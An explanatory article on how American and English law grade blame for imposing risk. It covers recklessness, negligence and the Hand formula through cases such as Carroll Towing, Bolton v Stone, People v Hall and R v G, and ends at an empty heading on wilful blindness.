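# Recklessness and Negligence: How the Law Grades Blame for Imposing Risk

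## What are recklessness and negligence, and how do they differ from intention?

Recklessness and negligence are grades of legal fault for putting other people in danger. A reckless person knows that an act is dangerous and goes ahead without a good enough reason. A negligent person fails to take the care that a reasonable person would take, and may never have noticed the danger. Neither needs to want anyone hurt, unlike a person who intends harm. A driver who steers at an enemy intends the collision. A driver who races through a crowded street for the thrill is reckless, and one who changes lanes without checking is negligent.

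If each of these drivers killed one pedestrian, the harm would be the same, but the blame and the sentence would differ. Culpability is the legal term for how much blame a person deserves, as distinct from how much harm the act does. Mens rea (Latin for "guilty mind") is the mental state that a particular crime requires.

American courts traditionally described mens rea in terms such as "malice aforethought" and "general intent", and some still do. Simons, in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?* (2003), illustrates the trouble this causes with the 1997 murder trial of a Massachusetts nanny after a baby in her care died. The judge told the jurors that she had acted with malice if a reasonable person, knowing what she knew, would have realised that her act created a substantial risk of death. Simons points out that, taken literally, this test would allow a murder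 conviction of a beginner driver who forgets to check the blind spot when changing lanes on a busy highway and causes a fatal crash.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, tried to clarify this vocabulary in its Model Penal Code of 1962, a model criminal statute for state legislatures. The drafters wanted legislatures to replace words like "maliciously" and "wickedly" with four terms: purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. H2O's *MPC culpability definitions*, a page in a free online casebook, explains that words like "maliciously" have no fixed meaning. A majority of states now use the Code's classification, according to The ALI Adviser's *Model Penal Code Section 2.02. General Requirements of Culpability*, an article by the institute's deputy director. Some adopted the wording almost unchanged, as the New Jersey provision in Justia's *2022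 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2022) illustrates.

### The five grades

Purpose is the highest grade of blame in the *Model Penal Code*. A person acts purposely with respect to a harm when it is his "conscious object" to cause it, and the Code treats "intentionally" as a synonym. The definition sets no minimum probability that the harm will occur, so a poor marksman who fires at a distant enemy, expecting to miss, still acts with the purpose of killing. Hoping for a harm is weaker than aiming at it. Under section 2.02, hope can substitute for awareness only with respect to an existing circumstance, such as whether the goods on offer are stolen, and not with respect to a future result. Simons found no reported case that rested on the hope clause alone, and he doubts that a bare desire is a proper basis for punishment.

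A person knowingly causes a result when he is aware that it is "practically certain" to follow from what he does, even if he isn't aiming for it. Justice Elena Kagan gave an example in *Borden v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court case, of a getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in his path and ploughs ahead. He would prefer a clear road, but he knows that the car will run the pedestrian down. The Code puts no number on "practically certain", and Simons wonders whether it means close to 100% or whether 80% might do. He also notes that Ohio's statute accepts awareness that a result will "probably" follow, which the Code's official commentary describes as more expansive than the Code's own standard.

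A person acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Almost every word there has work to do:

- "Consciously" means that the actor is aware of the risk at the time. That he ought to have been aware is not enough, and how a court establishes what was in his mind is a separate question.
- "Disregards" means that he goes ahead anyway.
- "Substantial" excludes trivial risks, though lawyers disagree on how to read it. Simons sets out two possibilities. There may be a fixed floor, say a 5% chance, below which no risk counts. Or the floor may move, so that a much smaller chance suffices when the possible harm is death or when the actor has no excuse for running the risk.
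- "Unjustifiable" means that the reasons for taking the risk were not good enough. The judgment belongs to the court or jury, and on the usual reading a defendant's sincere belief that the risk was worth taking is no defence.

Disregarding the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same position, so a small misjudgment about a known risk is not reckless.

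The definition of negligence repeats most of this language but changes the required mental state. A person acts negligently when he "should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk" but is not, and his failure to perceive it is a gross deviation from the care that a reasonable person would take. Simons (2002), in *Dimensions of Negligence in Criminal and Tort Law*, observes that awareness is the only difference between the Code's two lower grades.

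Strict liability, the fifth grade, requires no fault, so the actor is liable for the harm however much care he took. The Code's drafters disliked it in criminal law. Section 2.05 confines it to minor offences known as violations, and to offences in other statutes where the legislature's purpose to impose it "plainly appears".

In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threatening messages on Facebook, Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that purpose and knowledge are close together and courts do not often distinguish them, but that "a greater gap" separates both from recklessness (quoted in Ballotpedia's *Counterman v. Colorado*). She gave her reason in *Borden*. People who act with purpose or knowledge make a deliberate choice, fully aware of the harm to come, while reckless and negligent people show insufficient concern with a risk of harm (summarised in the American Law Institute's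 *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code*, 2021).

The difference between recklessness and intention can add years to a prison sentence. Charles Borden pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a convicted felon, which then carried a maximum of ten years. A federal statute raised that to a minimum of fifteen years for anyone with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". One of Borden's three was for reckless assault. The Supreme Court held that it did not count, and the four justices in the plurality reasoned that a reckless person does not direct force at anybody. Four dissenters would have counted it.

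### Crimes and torts

Fault matters in both criminal law and tort law. The purpose of criminal law is to condemn and punish. The state brings the case, and the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Tort law is the part of civil law that deals with injuries people do to one another, and its main purpose is compensation. The injured person, or the family of someone who has died, brings the case and only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. The same event can lead to both kinds of case, and a defendant acquitted in the criminal trial may still lose the civil suit.

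Most crimes require recklessness or something worse. When a statute names no mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness. Simons traces this default to the liberal idea that criminal liability should rest on a conscious choice to do wrong. The reckless person has made such a choice. As Justice Kagan put it in *Counterman*, reckless defendants "have done more than make a bad mistake". The negligent person may just have failed to think, and H2O's *People v. Cabrera* warns that punishing people for what they should have been aware of may be unjust.

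Only some legislatures accepted the drafters' choice of recklessness as the default. By a 1997 count that Simons cites, eleven states followed the Code, six chose negligence and one chose knowledge. Many other states that had adopted the Code's model had no default.

Homicide is the main exception among serious crimes, because most versions of the Code include an offence of negligent homicide. Even there, prosecutors must prove a gross deviation from reasonable care, which is more than the carelessness that would win a civil suit. Lawyers call this criminal negligence.

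Torts usually require only ordinary negligence, mostly because tort law and criminal law have different purposes. When a tort case begins, someone has already suffered a loss, and the court must decide whether it stays with the victim or passes to the person whose carelessness caused it. Making a careless defendant pay needs less justification than imprisoning him. But paying compensation does not mean he was entitled to act carelessly. Simons stresses that a world without the negligent act is clearly preferable to one in which the negligent person causes harm and then compensates for it.

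Negligence also means different things in tort and criminal law. In tort, it describes conduct that creates an unreasonable risk the actor could and should have prevented by taking a precaution. He may have been oblivious to the risk, fully aware of it, or anything in between. A driver who sees the pedestrians but trusts too much in his own skill is negligent in tort, and so is one who never looked. In the Model Penal Code, negligence describes the actor's unreasonable failure to notice the risk. For a crime such as negligent homicide, the prosecutor must prove both that the risk was unjustifiable and that the defendant was culpable for failing to perceive it.

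The Code defines negligence by a person's unawareness of risk, which does not describe some cases well. A clumsy surgeon, for example, knows that an unsteady hand is dangerous, and her fault lies in how she operates.

### One plant, five managers

Suppose a chemical plant leaks a toxic gas and exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, which here is 1,000 × 1/10,000, or 0.1 deaths. Ten such leaks would cause one death on average.

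Now keep the plant, the gas and the neighbours fixed, and change only the manager.

- The hostile manager keeps the leak going because a rival lives nearby and he hopes that the gas will kill him.
- The cost-cutting manager has read the risk figures and ignores them to save the price of a repair.
- The incurious manager never checked whether the plant leaks.
- The hospital manager knows the figures and keeps the plant running because a hospital depends on what it makes.
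- The unknowing manager could not have discovered the leak by any test available at the time.

The expected harm is 0.1 deaths in all five cases. The calculation does not depend on what the manager hoped, knew or was trying to achieve. A wider comparison of harms and benefits would weigh the gain to the hospital's patients against the 0.1 deaths, but that gain does not change the expected harm.

The grades do change, because the hostile manager acts with purpose towards his rival if he is aiming at the man's death, however small the chance of success. If he would have left the leak alone anyway, for the money, and merely relished the thought of his rival dying, he would have a hope but not a purpose, and his case would look much more like the cost-cutter's. Towards the other 999 neighbours, whose deaths he does not seek, he is at most reckless.

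The cost-cutting manager is the standard case of recklessness. She is aware of the risk and disregards it, and a modest saving is a poor reason for endangering lives. It is less clear whether the risk is "substantial". With a fixed floor of 5%, a 1-in-10,000 risk to any one neighbour falls far short. But if the risks to the 1,000 neighbours are independent, the chance that at least one of them dies is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, which is above the floor. Under a moving floor, the gravity of death and the weakness of her excuse would both help the prosecution. A jury could reasonably convict her of recklessness if someone died, though the figures alone do not guarantee it.

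Whether the incurious manager is criminally negligent depends on how bad the lapse was. Skipping every inspection of a plant full of toxic gas is plausibly a gross deviation from reasonable care. Missing one reading probably is not, although it could still support a tort claim. If he avoided the inspection because he suspected what it would find, his legal position is worse.

The hospital manager has the same information as the cost-cutter. If supplying the hospital is a good enough reason to run this risk, the risk is justifiable, and she is neither reckless nor negligent, nor at fault in any other way. But if a cheap filter would have stopped the leak without interrupting supply, the need to supply the hospital no longer justifies leaving the neighbours exposed, and her blame is closer to the cost-cutter's.

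Only strict liability could make the unknowing manager liable, and even that is uncertain. Under the rule in *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an 1868 English decision, people who bring dangerous things onto their land are liable for the damage if those things escape. Simons notes that this liability extends only to foreseeable harms. A manager who knew that the gas was poisonous but could not have detected the leak might well have to pay, while one who had no reason to think that the gas could hurt anyone probably would not.

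| Manager | Fault towards the neighbours, in criminal law | Position in tort if a neighbour dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Purpose (towards the rival) | Liable for an intentional wrong | 0.1 |
| Cost-cutting | Recklessness, if the risk counts as substantial | Negligent at least | 0.1 |
| Incurious | Criminal negligence, if the lapse was gross | Negligent, if a reasonable manager would have checked | 0.1 |
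| Hospital | None, if the risk was justified | Not negligent, if the risk was reasonable | 0.1 |
| Unknowing | None | Strict liability at most | 0.1 |

The table does not include knowledge, because knowing that there is a risk of death is different from knowing that a death will follow. Three of the managers may know the risk figures, but a death is not practically certain when there is about a 90% chance that nobody dies. Even Ohio's looser test, that the result will "probably" follow, is not met. If the danger were a single explosion that would kill all 1,000 neighbours together, the expected harm would still be 0.1 deaths, but the chance of any death would fall to 1 in 10,000.

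A larger population would change this. With 100,000 neighbours at the same individual risk, the expected toll is ten deaths, and the chance that everyone survives is about 1 in 22,000. A manager who understood those figures would be practically certain that somebody would die, even though each neighbour's risk was still only 1 in 10,000. A court would then have to decide whether being certain that someone will die, without knowing who, is enough for knowledge.

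## When is taking a risk unjustified in the eyes of the law?

Only the cost-cutting manager was reckless, because the hospital manager had a good enough reason for leaving the leak alone. Tort judges have come closest to expressing the test for a good enough reason as arithmetic.

### The Hand formula

The best-known test comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), an appeal about a sunken barge. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, decided the case.

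In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour, and five other barges were tied up outside her. A tug came to move a barge from the next pier, and two men from the tug adjusted the *Anna C*'s lines carelessly. All six barges broke loose and drifted downriver. The *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near her bottom. Two tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but she sank because nobody knew she was leaking. Her attendant, known as a bargee, had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke away and had no excuse for his absence.

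The barge's owner wanted compensation. The companies behind the tug replied that the owner was partly to blame, because the bargee should have been on board. Hand went through a century of cases about absent bargees and found no general rule. There could not be one, he explained, because an owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

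B < P × L

The right-hand side is the expected harm, the same kind of quantity as the 0.1 deaths at the chemical plant. Hand's test compares that harm with the cost of preventing it.

He put no figures into the formula, so these are invented. Suppose a sinking costs $20,000, a bargee on board would always prevent it, and keeping him there costs $10 a day.

| Conditions | Chance of sinking that day (P) | P × L | B | Leaving the barge unattended |
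|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm forecast | 1 in 100 | $200 | $10 | Negligent |
| Busy harbour in winter | 1 in 1,000 | $20 | $10 | Negligent |
| Quiet harbour in summer | 1 in 10,000 | $2 | $10 | Not negligent |

This is why Hand could find no general rule. The same absence is careless in January and reasonable in July.

Only the harm that the precaution would have prevented counts. If a bargee could save only two leaking barges in five, his presence on the busy winter day would be worth $8 instead of $20, and the owner could reasonably do without him. Hand made a similar distinction in the real case. The men from the tug would have ignored any protest from the bargee about the lines, so his absence did not cause the breakaway, and the owner recovered the full cost of the collision. But a bargee would have found the leak and called for help, so the owner recovered only two thirds of the loss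 from the sinking.

Courts can apply the same comparison to each further precaution. In the chemical plant example, if a court values a life at $10 million, the expected harm of the leak is $1 million. A filter that costs $200,000 and stops 90% of the gas prevents $900,000 of expected harm, so a manager who does not fit it is negligent. A second filter, at $300,000, would stop 90% of the remaining gas but prevent only $90,000 of expected harm. Under the formula, the manager may reasonably leave it out, even though the neighbours still face an expected 0.01 deaths. A jury may nevertheless react angrily to a company that has made this calculation.

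### Small risks and cheap precautions

English judges reached similar results without algebra, and they added some limits. In *Bolton v Stone*, decided by the House of Lords in 1951, Miss Stone sued the committee and members of a cricket club near Manchester after a ball struck her as she stood in the road outside her house. The batsman had hit it almost 100 yards, over a fence whose top was 17 feet above the pitch. Two people who had been members for more than thirty years had never seen a hit like it there. Balls had reached the road before, but only about six times in several decades.

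Miss Stone argued that the cricket club was liable because it knew a ball could injure someone outside its ground. Lord Porter thought that such a strict duty would make it impossible to fly an aeroplane or drive a car, because an accident is always possible. Injury had to be probable enough for a reasonable person to anticipate it. She lost, but the club seems to have let her keep the damages that a lower court had awarded, according to The New Oxford Companion to Law's *Bolton v Stone (1951)*. The decision did not protect all cricketers. Kevan, a barrister, notes that in 1977 the Court of Appeal held other cricketers negligent every time they hit a ball out of their ground.

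The law does not ignore small risks, although the cricket case might suggest otherwise. The Privy Council, a court in London, made this clear in *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)* (1966), an appeal from Australia. Engineers on the ship *Wagon Mound* had carelessly let a large quantity of furnace oil overflow into Sydney Harbour. It drifted to a wharf where welders were repairing two other ships. Oil of this kind is extremely hard to light in the open, but two days later it caught fire, probably because hot metal fell on something flammable floating in it. The owners of the two ships claimed £81,000.

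The trial judge had rejected their claim in negligence because a fire was possible only in "very exceptional circumstances". The Privy Council disagreed. Lord Reid explained that a reasonable person ignores a small but real risk only if he has a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The engineers had no such reason. Spilling the oil was an offence and wasted money, and they could easily have stopped it.

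Hand's formula gives the same two answers. If a ball would injure someone in the road once in 5,000 years and the injury would cost £5,000, the expected harm is £1 a year, and any higher fence would cost more than that. For the oil, a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing £81,000 is an expected harm of only about £8, but the burden of stopping the leak was zero.

The English approach differs from the Hand formula in two respects. Judges first discard possibilities so far-fetched that no reasonable person would give them any thought, however easy they would be to prevent. They then start from a presumption in favour of safety, so the defendant must have a good reason for leaving any remaining risk in place. Under the Hand formula, a precaution is unnecessary if it costs even a dollar more than the harm it would prevent.

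### Why industry custom is not a complete defence

A defendant who cannot show that the burden of a precaution outweighed the risk may argue that nobody else in the trade took it either. The leading American case on this argument is another of Hand's opinions, the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were each towing three barges of coal when they ran into a storm, and the last barge in each tow sank. According to Open Casebook's *T.J. Hooper v. Northern Barge Corp*, a radio weather report would have persuaded the captains to shelter in a harbour, but their employer had not given them radios, and the private sets they had brought along were broken.

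No custom required tugs to carry radios, and only some did. But a suitable set was cheap and reasonably reliable, according to Casebriefs' summary of the case, and weather forecasts went out twice a day. Hand accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but said it could not be the measure of prudence because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up a new device. The court held the tug company liable, since some precautions are so important that a defendant has no excuse for omitting them even if everyone else does too.

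Custom still counts as evidence because it often reflects long experience of what works and what a trade can afford. In the barge case, Hand left open whether custom should decide if a bargee could spend the night ashore. Custom is weaker evidence when outsiders bear the losses, because every firm in a trade can then save money by omitting the same cheap precaution. It is also of little help with a new technology, for which no custom has had time to form.

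### Whose benefits count?

The main objection to the Hand formula is that it allows one person's gain to outweigh another person's safety. The formula compares the total burden with the total risk, regardless of who bears each. If a factory owner can save $2 million by leaving out a safety device that would prevent $1 million of expected injury to the neighbours, leaving it out is reasonable under the formula. The owner keeps the $2 million, while the neighbours bear the risk without gaining anything or being consulted.

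In the cricket case, Lord Reid wrote that the difficulty of removing a risk should not count at all, and that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there. By the time of the oil case, he allowed expense to count, but only as a reason to tolerate a risk that was already small.

Defenders of the formula can reply that people who impose risks also bear them. Drivers endanger one another, and a rule that forbade every risk not worth taking for the victim's own sake would forbid ordinary activities such as driving. Over time, a rule that weighs costs against harms leaves most people better off, including most of those at risk. The formula also requires the owner to take as much care as he would if he were going to suffer his neighbours' injuries himself. In the barge case, Hand held an owner to that standard in looking after his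 own property.

This reply works well for traffic, but it is weaker for the factory. The neighbours do not impose a comparable risk on the owner, and they may never gain enough in other ways to make up for what they lose by living there. When only one side imposes the risk, the English requirement of a good reason for leaving any real danger in place seems fairer than simply comparing totals. Strict liability can also help by making the owner pay for injuries even when taking the risk was reasonable. The neighbours then get compensation, but they still have no say in whether the owner exposes them to the risk.

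Courts exclude some gains altogether. Lord Reid thought that Miss Stone would have won if the activity that injured her had been unlawful, so a defendant cannot offset the danger with the profits of an offence. The burden of a precaution includes more than money and can fall on people other than the defendant. Hand counted the freedom of the bargee, who was only an employee, writing that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". The benefits to the hospital's patients count in the same way, and a company that builds AI systems would want a court to count the benefits it expects for the public. In each case, the gain has to depend on running the risk.

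### Substantial and unjustifiable risk in criminal law

The Model Penal Code contains no formula for deciding when a risk is unjustified. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* reproduces an example that the Code's drafters used to explain their test for recklessness. A surgeon performs an operation that he knows is very likely to kill the patient, but he reasonably thinks that the patient has no safer chance. Although he knowingly takes a substantial risk, he is not reckless, because he has a proper purpose.

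Suppose that 80 in 100 patients die during the operation, but all 100 would die within a month without it. The operation gives each patient a 20% chance of survival at the risk of losing a few weeks of life. Nothing would justify a surgeon performing it on a healthy person to practise the technique, even if the chance of death were the same. Operating on the dying patient is also easier to defend than the factory example, because the patient who bears the risk is the one who stands to benefit.

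The Model Penal Code's drafters listed what the jury should weigh: the nature and degree of the risk, the nature and purpose of the conduct, and the circumstances known to the actor. They did not say how much weight each should have. They conceded that any statement of the final standard would "beg the question in the last analysis", and that the jury would have to decide whether the conduct deserved condemnation. Critics complained that the definition was too abstract for jurors to understand. Treiman (1981), in *Recklessness and the Model Penal Code*, answered that it was no more complex than negligence in tort, which jurors already had to apply.

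The Code's requirement of a "gross deviation" sets a higher bar than tort does, and the barge figures show roughly how much higher. On the busy winter day, the barge owner saved $10 and accepted $20 of expected harm. That is negligent by a small margin, and a jury would be unlikely to call it a gross deviation. With a storm forecast, he accepted $200 of expected harm to save the same $10, and a jury might call that a gross deviation. No court uses a fixed ratio, and the comparison only helps in judging how far the defendant fell short.

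The Code compares the actor with a person in the actor's situation. It calls this a "law-abiding person" in its definition of recklessness and a "reasonable person" in its definition of negligence, but Simons reports that the drafters do not seem to have intended any difference. Under the Hawaii commentary, a jury would consider that the actor was blind or had just received a blow to the head, but not the actor's intelligence or temperament, because the standard would then no longer be objective.

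### How likely must the harm be?

The dispute over the word "substantial" matters most when a terrible harm is improbable. If the word requires a fixed minimum probability, such as Simons's illustrative 5%, a person who knowingly takes a smaller risk is not reckless, but he may be if the required probability falls as the potential harm becomes more serious.

The Supreme Court of Colorado faced a version of this question in *People v. Hall* (2000). Nathan Hall was skiing on Vail mountain when he flew off a knoll and hit Allen Cobb, who was crossing the slope below. Cobb died of brain injuries. Prosecutors charged Hall with reckless manslaughter, but two lower courts dismissed the charge. According to a summary by the Colorado Judicial Branch (2024), the second court reasoned that his skiing was not "likely" to kill anyone.

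The Supreme Court held that a risk of death can be substantial even when death is unlikely, because whether a risk is substantial depends on both the probability and the magnitude of the harm. The court's example was a person who loads one bullet into a revolver, points it at someone's head and pulls the trigger. The chance of death is only one in six, but the risk is plainly substantial. A high probability of a very minor harm probably is not a substantial risk. The court sent Hall to trial, partly because he knew the danger. A case brief from Stetson University describes him as a former ski racer trained in ski safety who had skied straight down a dangerous section and lost control. The jury found him guilty of criminally negligent homicide, according to the Denver Gazette's *Skier guilty of homicide in fatal collision at Colorado resort*.

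The revolver disproves the view that "substantial" means "more likely than not", but its one-in-six chance of death, about 17%, satisfies both a 5% floor and a sliding scale. A machine with 100 chambers and one bullet would separate the two tests, because the chance of death falls to 1%. Someone who aims this machine at a stranger for amusement is reckless on a sliding scale, because he has no excuse, but not under a 5% floor. Simons finds some support for the sliding scale in a footnote to the Code's official commentary, which suggests that less substantial risks might suffice where "there is no pretense of any justification". He also finds support for the floor, since the commentary requires awareness that the risk is substantial but not awareness that it is unjustifiable, as if these were separate questions.

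As with the chemical plant, whether a risk exceeds the floor also depends on whether one counts the risk to each person or the chance that anybody dies. If the man with the machine pulls the trigger once at each of six strangers, the chance that at least one dies is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9%. That is above the floor, although he has treated no stranger worse than before.

Suppose a single event has a 1% chance of killing a million people and otherwise kills nobody. The expected harm is 10,000 deaths, which is 200,000 times the 0.05 expected deaths from a 5% chance of one death. Yet the 5% chance meets the floor and the 1% chance does not. Counting the chance that anyone dies, rather than each person's chance of dying, makes no difference here. Because the victims live or die together, both stay at 1% no matter how many people are in danger. A fixed floor would therefore exempt the gravest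 risks from the law of recklessness if they were improbable enough.

On a sliding scale, a 1% chance of a million deaths is clearly a substantial risk, but running it is reckless only if it is also unjustifiable. Suppose engineers believe that a dam above a large city has a 10% chance of collapsing unless they repair it, and that the repair itself has a 1% chance of bringing it down. Like the surgeon, they are right to go ahead. An owner who runs the same 1% risk to avoid paying for a safer method has no such defence.

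Requiring a risk to be substantial has some advantages. It gives people clearer warning of what is criminal, and jurors find a factual question such as "did he know of a 5% risk?" easier than an open moral one. It also protects people who create tiny risks in everyday life, although careful drivers, for example, would be protected without it because their risks are justified. Simons suggests that the drafters could have left out the word "substantial" and relied on "unjustifiable" alone.

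A sliding scale also needs a limit. If a large enough harm could make any probability substantial, a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths would count as heavily as one certain death, and people can imagine a one-in-a-billion disaster following from almost anything. The distinction English tort judges draw between real and far-fetched risks would help set that limit. It depends on whether there is a serious reason to believe in the danger, and a 1% estimate from competent engineers would easily meet that test.

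A court that followed *People v. Hall* would probably find that a 1% chance of a million deaths is a substantial risk. The Colorado court said that a low probability can be enough when the potential harm is great, and that reasoning covers the 1% chance in principle. But the court was deciding a case about one skier, and the example it gave was a one-in-six risk.

### When nobody knows the odds

In all these examples, somebody knows the probability. Often nobody does, and tort courts then ask what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have believed. That question decided two lawsuits over the same Sydney fire. The owners of the wharf lost because the court accepted that the engineers of the ship that spilled the oil could not have known it would burn on water. The owners of the damaged ships won on different evidence, which showed that a competent engineer would have known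 it was possible.

The Hand formula can still be useful when the probability of harm isn't known precisely. Dividing the burden of a precaution by the loss it would prevent gives the probability above which the precaution is worthwhile. If lowering the water behind a dam costs $5 million, and a collapse would cost $10 billion, that probability is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. The owner only has to decide whether the true chance of collapse is above or below that.

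Suppose one engineer puts the chance of collapse at 1 in 100, another puts it at 1 in 100,000, and the owner has no reason to trust either more than the other. The average of the two is about 0.5%, ten times the break-even figure. The lower estimate hardly affects the result, since the average would still be about 0.5% if that estimate were zero. This arithmetic is not a rule of law, but it suggests why a reasonable owner cannot simply choose the estimate that suits him. Finding out more is also a precaution with its own burden. If a $200,000 survey would settle the disagreement, an owner who does not order it has little excuse.

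Criminal law requires more, because the defendant must have been aware of a substantial risk. Simons reports Treiman's view that a person may meet this requirement if he knows that he has little idea how large the risk is but realises that it could well be substantial.

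## What must a person or a company have known to be reckless?

Under both the Model Penal Code and English law, a person is reckless only if they are aware of the risk. English judges adopted this requirement in 1957, abandoned it in 1981 and returned to it in 2003.

### Three English cases

In the Court of Criminal Appeal's *Regina v. Cunningham* (1957), the defendant was short of money and tore the gas meter off its pipes in the cellar of an empty house in Bradford where he was going to live. He took eight shillings from the meter but did not turn off the gas, though there was a stop tap within two feet. The gas seeped through a wall of loosely cemented rubble and partly asphyxiated Sarah Wade, who was asleep next door.

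Cunningham pleaded guilty to stealing the meter. He appealed against a second conviction, for "maliciously" causing Mrs Wade to take a noxious thing and so endangering her life. The trial judge had told the jury that "malicious" meant wicked, and the theft was plainly wicked. The appeal judges held that the defendant must either have intended that particular kind of harm or have been reckless, meaning that he foresaw the harm might happen and took the risk anyway. A man stealing a meter may not think about the gas at all. The jury had never had to decide whether Cunningham did, so the court quashed the conviction.

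Parliament replaced "maliciously" with "reckless" in the Criminal Damage Act 1971, and the House of Lords later had to interpret the new word. A man named Caldwell had a grievance against the owner of a hotel where he had been working. One night he got very drunk, broke a window and started a fire in a ground-floor room while about ten guests were living there. He said he was so drunk that the danger to them had never crossed his mind. The House of Lords decided the case, *Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis Appellant and Caldwell Respondent* (1981), in March 1981, although lawyers usually cite it by the 1982 volume of law reports.

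Lord Diplock, for the majority, defined recklessness to include creating an obvious risk without giving it any thought. Crosby (2008), in *Recklessness*, sets out the two main reasons for this definition. Diplock thought it unrealistic to expect jurors to decide, beyond reasonable doubt, whether the risk had crossed a defendant's mind or narrowly failed to. He also thought that a man too angry or drunk to think about the danger was as blameworthy as one who notices it and trusts to luck.

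The new definition had a gap. It seemed not to cover someone who considered whether there was a risk and wrongly decided there was none, because he had neither recognised the risk nor failed to think about it. No defendant ever used the gap successfully. In a 1987 case, a martial arts student tried to use it after he kicked out at a shop window to show his friends how precisely he could stop, and broke it. He claimed to have eliminated the risk. The appeal court concluded from his evidence that he thought he had reduced the risk as far as he could, and so knew that some remained.

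Lord Diplock's definition was harshest on people who could not have noticed the danger. In *Elliott v C* (1983), a 14-year-old girl with learning difficulties set fire to a garden shed. The magistrates acquitted her, but a higher court reversed their decision because an ordinary prudent person would have seen the risk. Academic lawyers had objected to the definition from the start. In *Recklessness Redefined*, Glanville Williams (1981) wrote that Lord Diplock's ruling, taken at face value, was "a slap-happy repudiation" of a concept the courts had carefully developed.

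The House of Lords changed its mind in *R v G* (2003). Two boys aged 11 and 12 had set fire to newspapers in the yard behind a shop, thrown them under a plastic dustbin and left. They expected the papers to burn out on the concrete, according to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 13 Interactive key cases*. The fire spread to the shop and neighbouring buildings and did about £1 million of damage. The prosecution accepted that neither boy had seen any risk of that, but the trial judge had to tell the jury to ignore their age, and the jury convicted them.

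The Lords overruled *Caldwell* and allowed the boys' appeal. According to the law report in the Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, they reasoned that Parliament had meant only to modernise the word "maliciously", not to change the mental state it required. They also held that a conviction for a serious crime should depend on a culpable state of mind. A person who genuinely does not perceive a risk may be stupid or unimaginative, but should not be punished for that. They thought it neither moral nor just to convict anyone, least of all a child, because somebody else would have noticed the danger.

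Crosby objects that the 2003 rule acquits callous people who never think about others, and would prefer a test of whether the defendant was capable of noticing the risk. That argument holds only if people can deserve blame for a risk they never noticed.

### What the actor must be aware of

A person can be reckless without foreseeing exactly what happens. It would have been enough for Cunningham to foresee that the gas might injure someone, even if he did not think of Mrs Wade or know how ill she would become. In criminal damage cases after *Cunningham*, the courts held that foresight of "some" damage was enough, so a man who burns down a fence cannot defend himself by saying he expected only to scorch it.

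English and American law differ on how large a risk the person must be aware of. Under *R v G*, awareness of any risk is enough, and its size matters when the jury decides whether taking it was reasonable. Under the Model Penal Code, as Simons reads its commentary, the person must be aware that the risk is substantial. Knowing that one of a revolver's six chambers is loaded is enough, even if he doesn't think of the risk as "substantial".

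Recklessness depends on how large a risk the person believed he was taking. Suppose a foreman lifts a load over a busy pavement, thinking there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that the cable will snap, when the true chance is 1 in 10. He has consciously taken only the 1-in-10,000 risk. Under a definition from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England, a jury should consider the degree of risk "which he knows to be present" (quoted in Crosby). The foreman may still be negligent for underestimating the risk so badly.

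A defendant does not need to know that the risk is unjustified. If he did, a man who cared nothing for other people's lives could never be reckless, because he would always think his own convenience justified the risk. The jury decides whether the risk was justified, but on the facts as the defendant knew them. The hospital manager at the chemical plant had a good reason for leaving the leak alone because she knew that patients depended on the plant. If the cost-cutting manager's plant also supplied a hospital, but she had never heard of it, the benefit to patients could not have been her reason for taking the risk. Under both the Code and *R v G*, it would not be one of the circumstances known to her.

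### Self-deception and forgetting

People do not always think about a danger they know of. In *R v Parker* (1977), a man lost his temper with a public telephone and broke it by slamming down the receiver. The Court of Appeal said that if he had not foreseen the damage, he had deliberately closed his mind to the obvious. In *R v Stephenson* (1979), the same court held that the risk must have entered the defendant's mind, even if he had then "suppressed it or driven it out". Crosby points out that a person can only suppress a thought he has had, and that Parker quite possibly never thought about the telephone at all.

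A manager who reads that her plant may leak and then refuses to think about it is therefore still reckless. But suppose she convinces herself, because she wants it to be true, that engineers always exaggerate and that the leak is harmless. If she sincerely believes this when she decides to keep the plant running, she is not consciously disregarding a risk, and she can be guilty of criminal negligence at most. Jurors may doubt that she had no suspicion left. Someone who has only convinced herself that a risk is small still knows that it exists, as the martial arts student did.

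Forgetting is different because nobody chooses it. A nurse might read in the morning that a patient is allergic to penicillin, forget, and give him some in the afternoon, though the information is still somewhere in her memory. In *R v Murphy*, a 1980 case on reckless driving, Lord Justice Eveleigh was willing to count knowledge "stored in the brain and available if called upon", and Lord Diplock later approved. Even Williams, who opposed Lord Diplock's definition, accepted that a person knows things he could bring to mind at will.

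This makes sense for a driver, who knows that bad driving kills people even when he isn't thinking about it. It works less well for the nurse, who would have stopped if she had remembered the allergy. Recklessness under the Code requires "consciously" disregarding a risk, and a person cannot consciously disregard what she has forgotten. On that wording, the nurse is at most negligent.

### Wilful blindness

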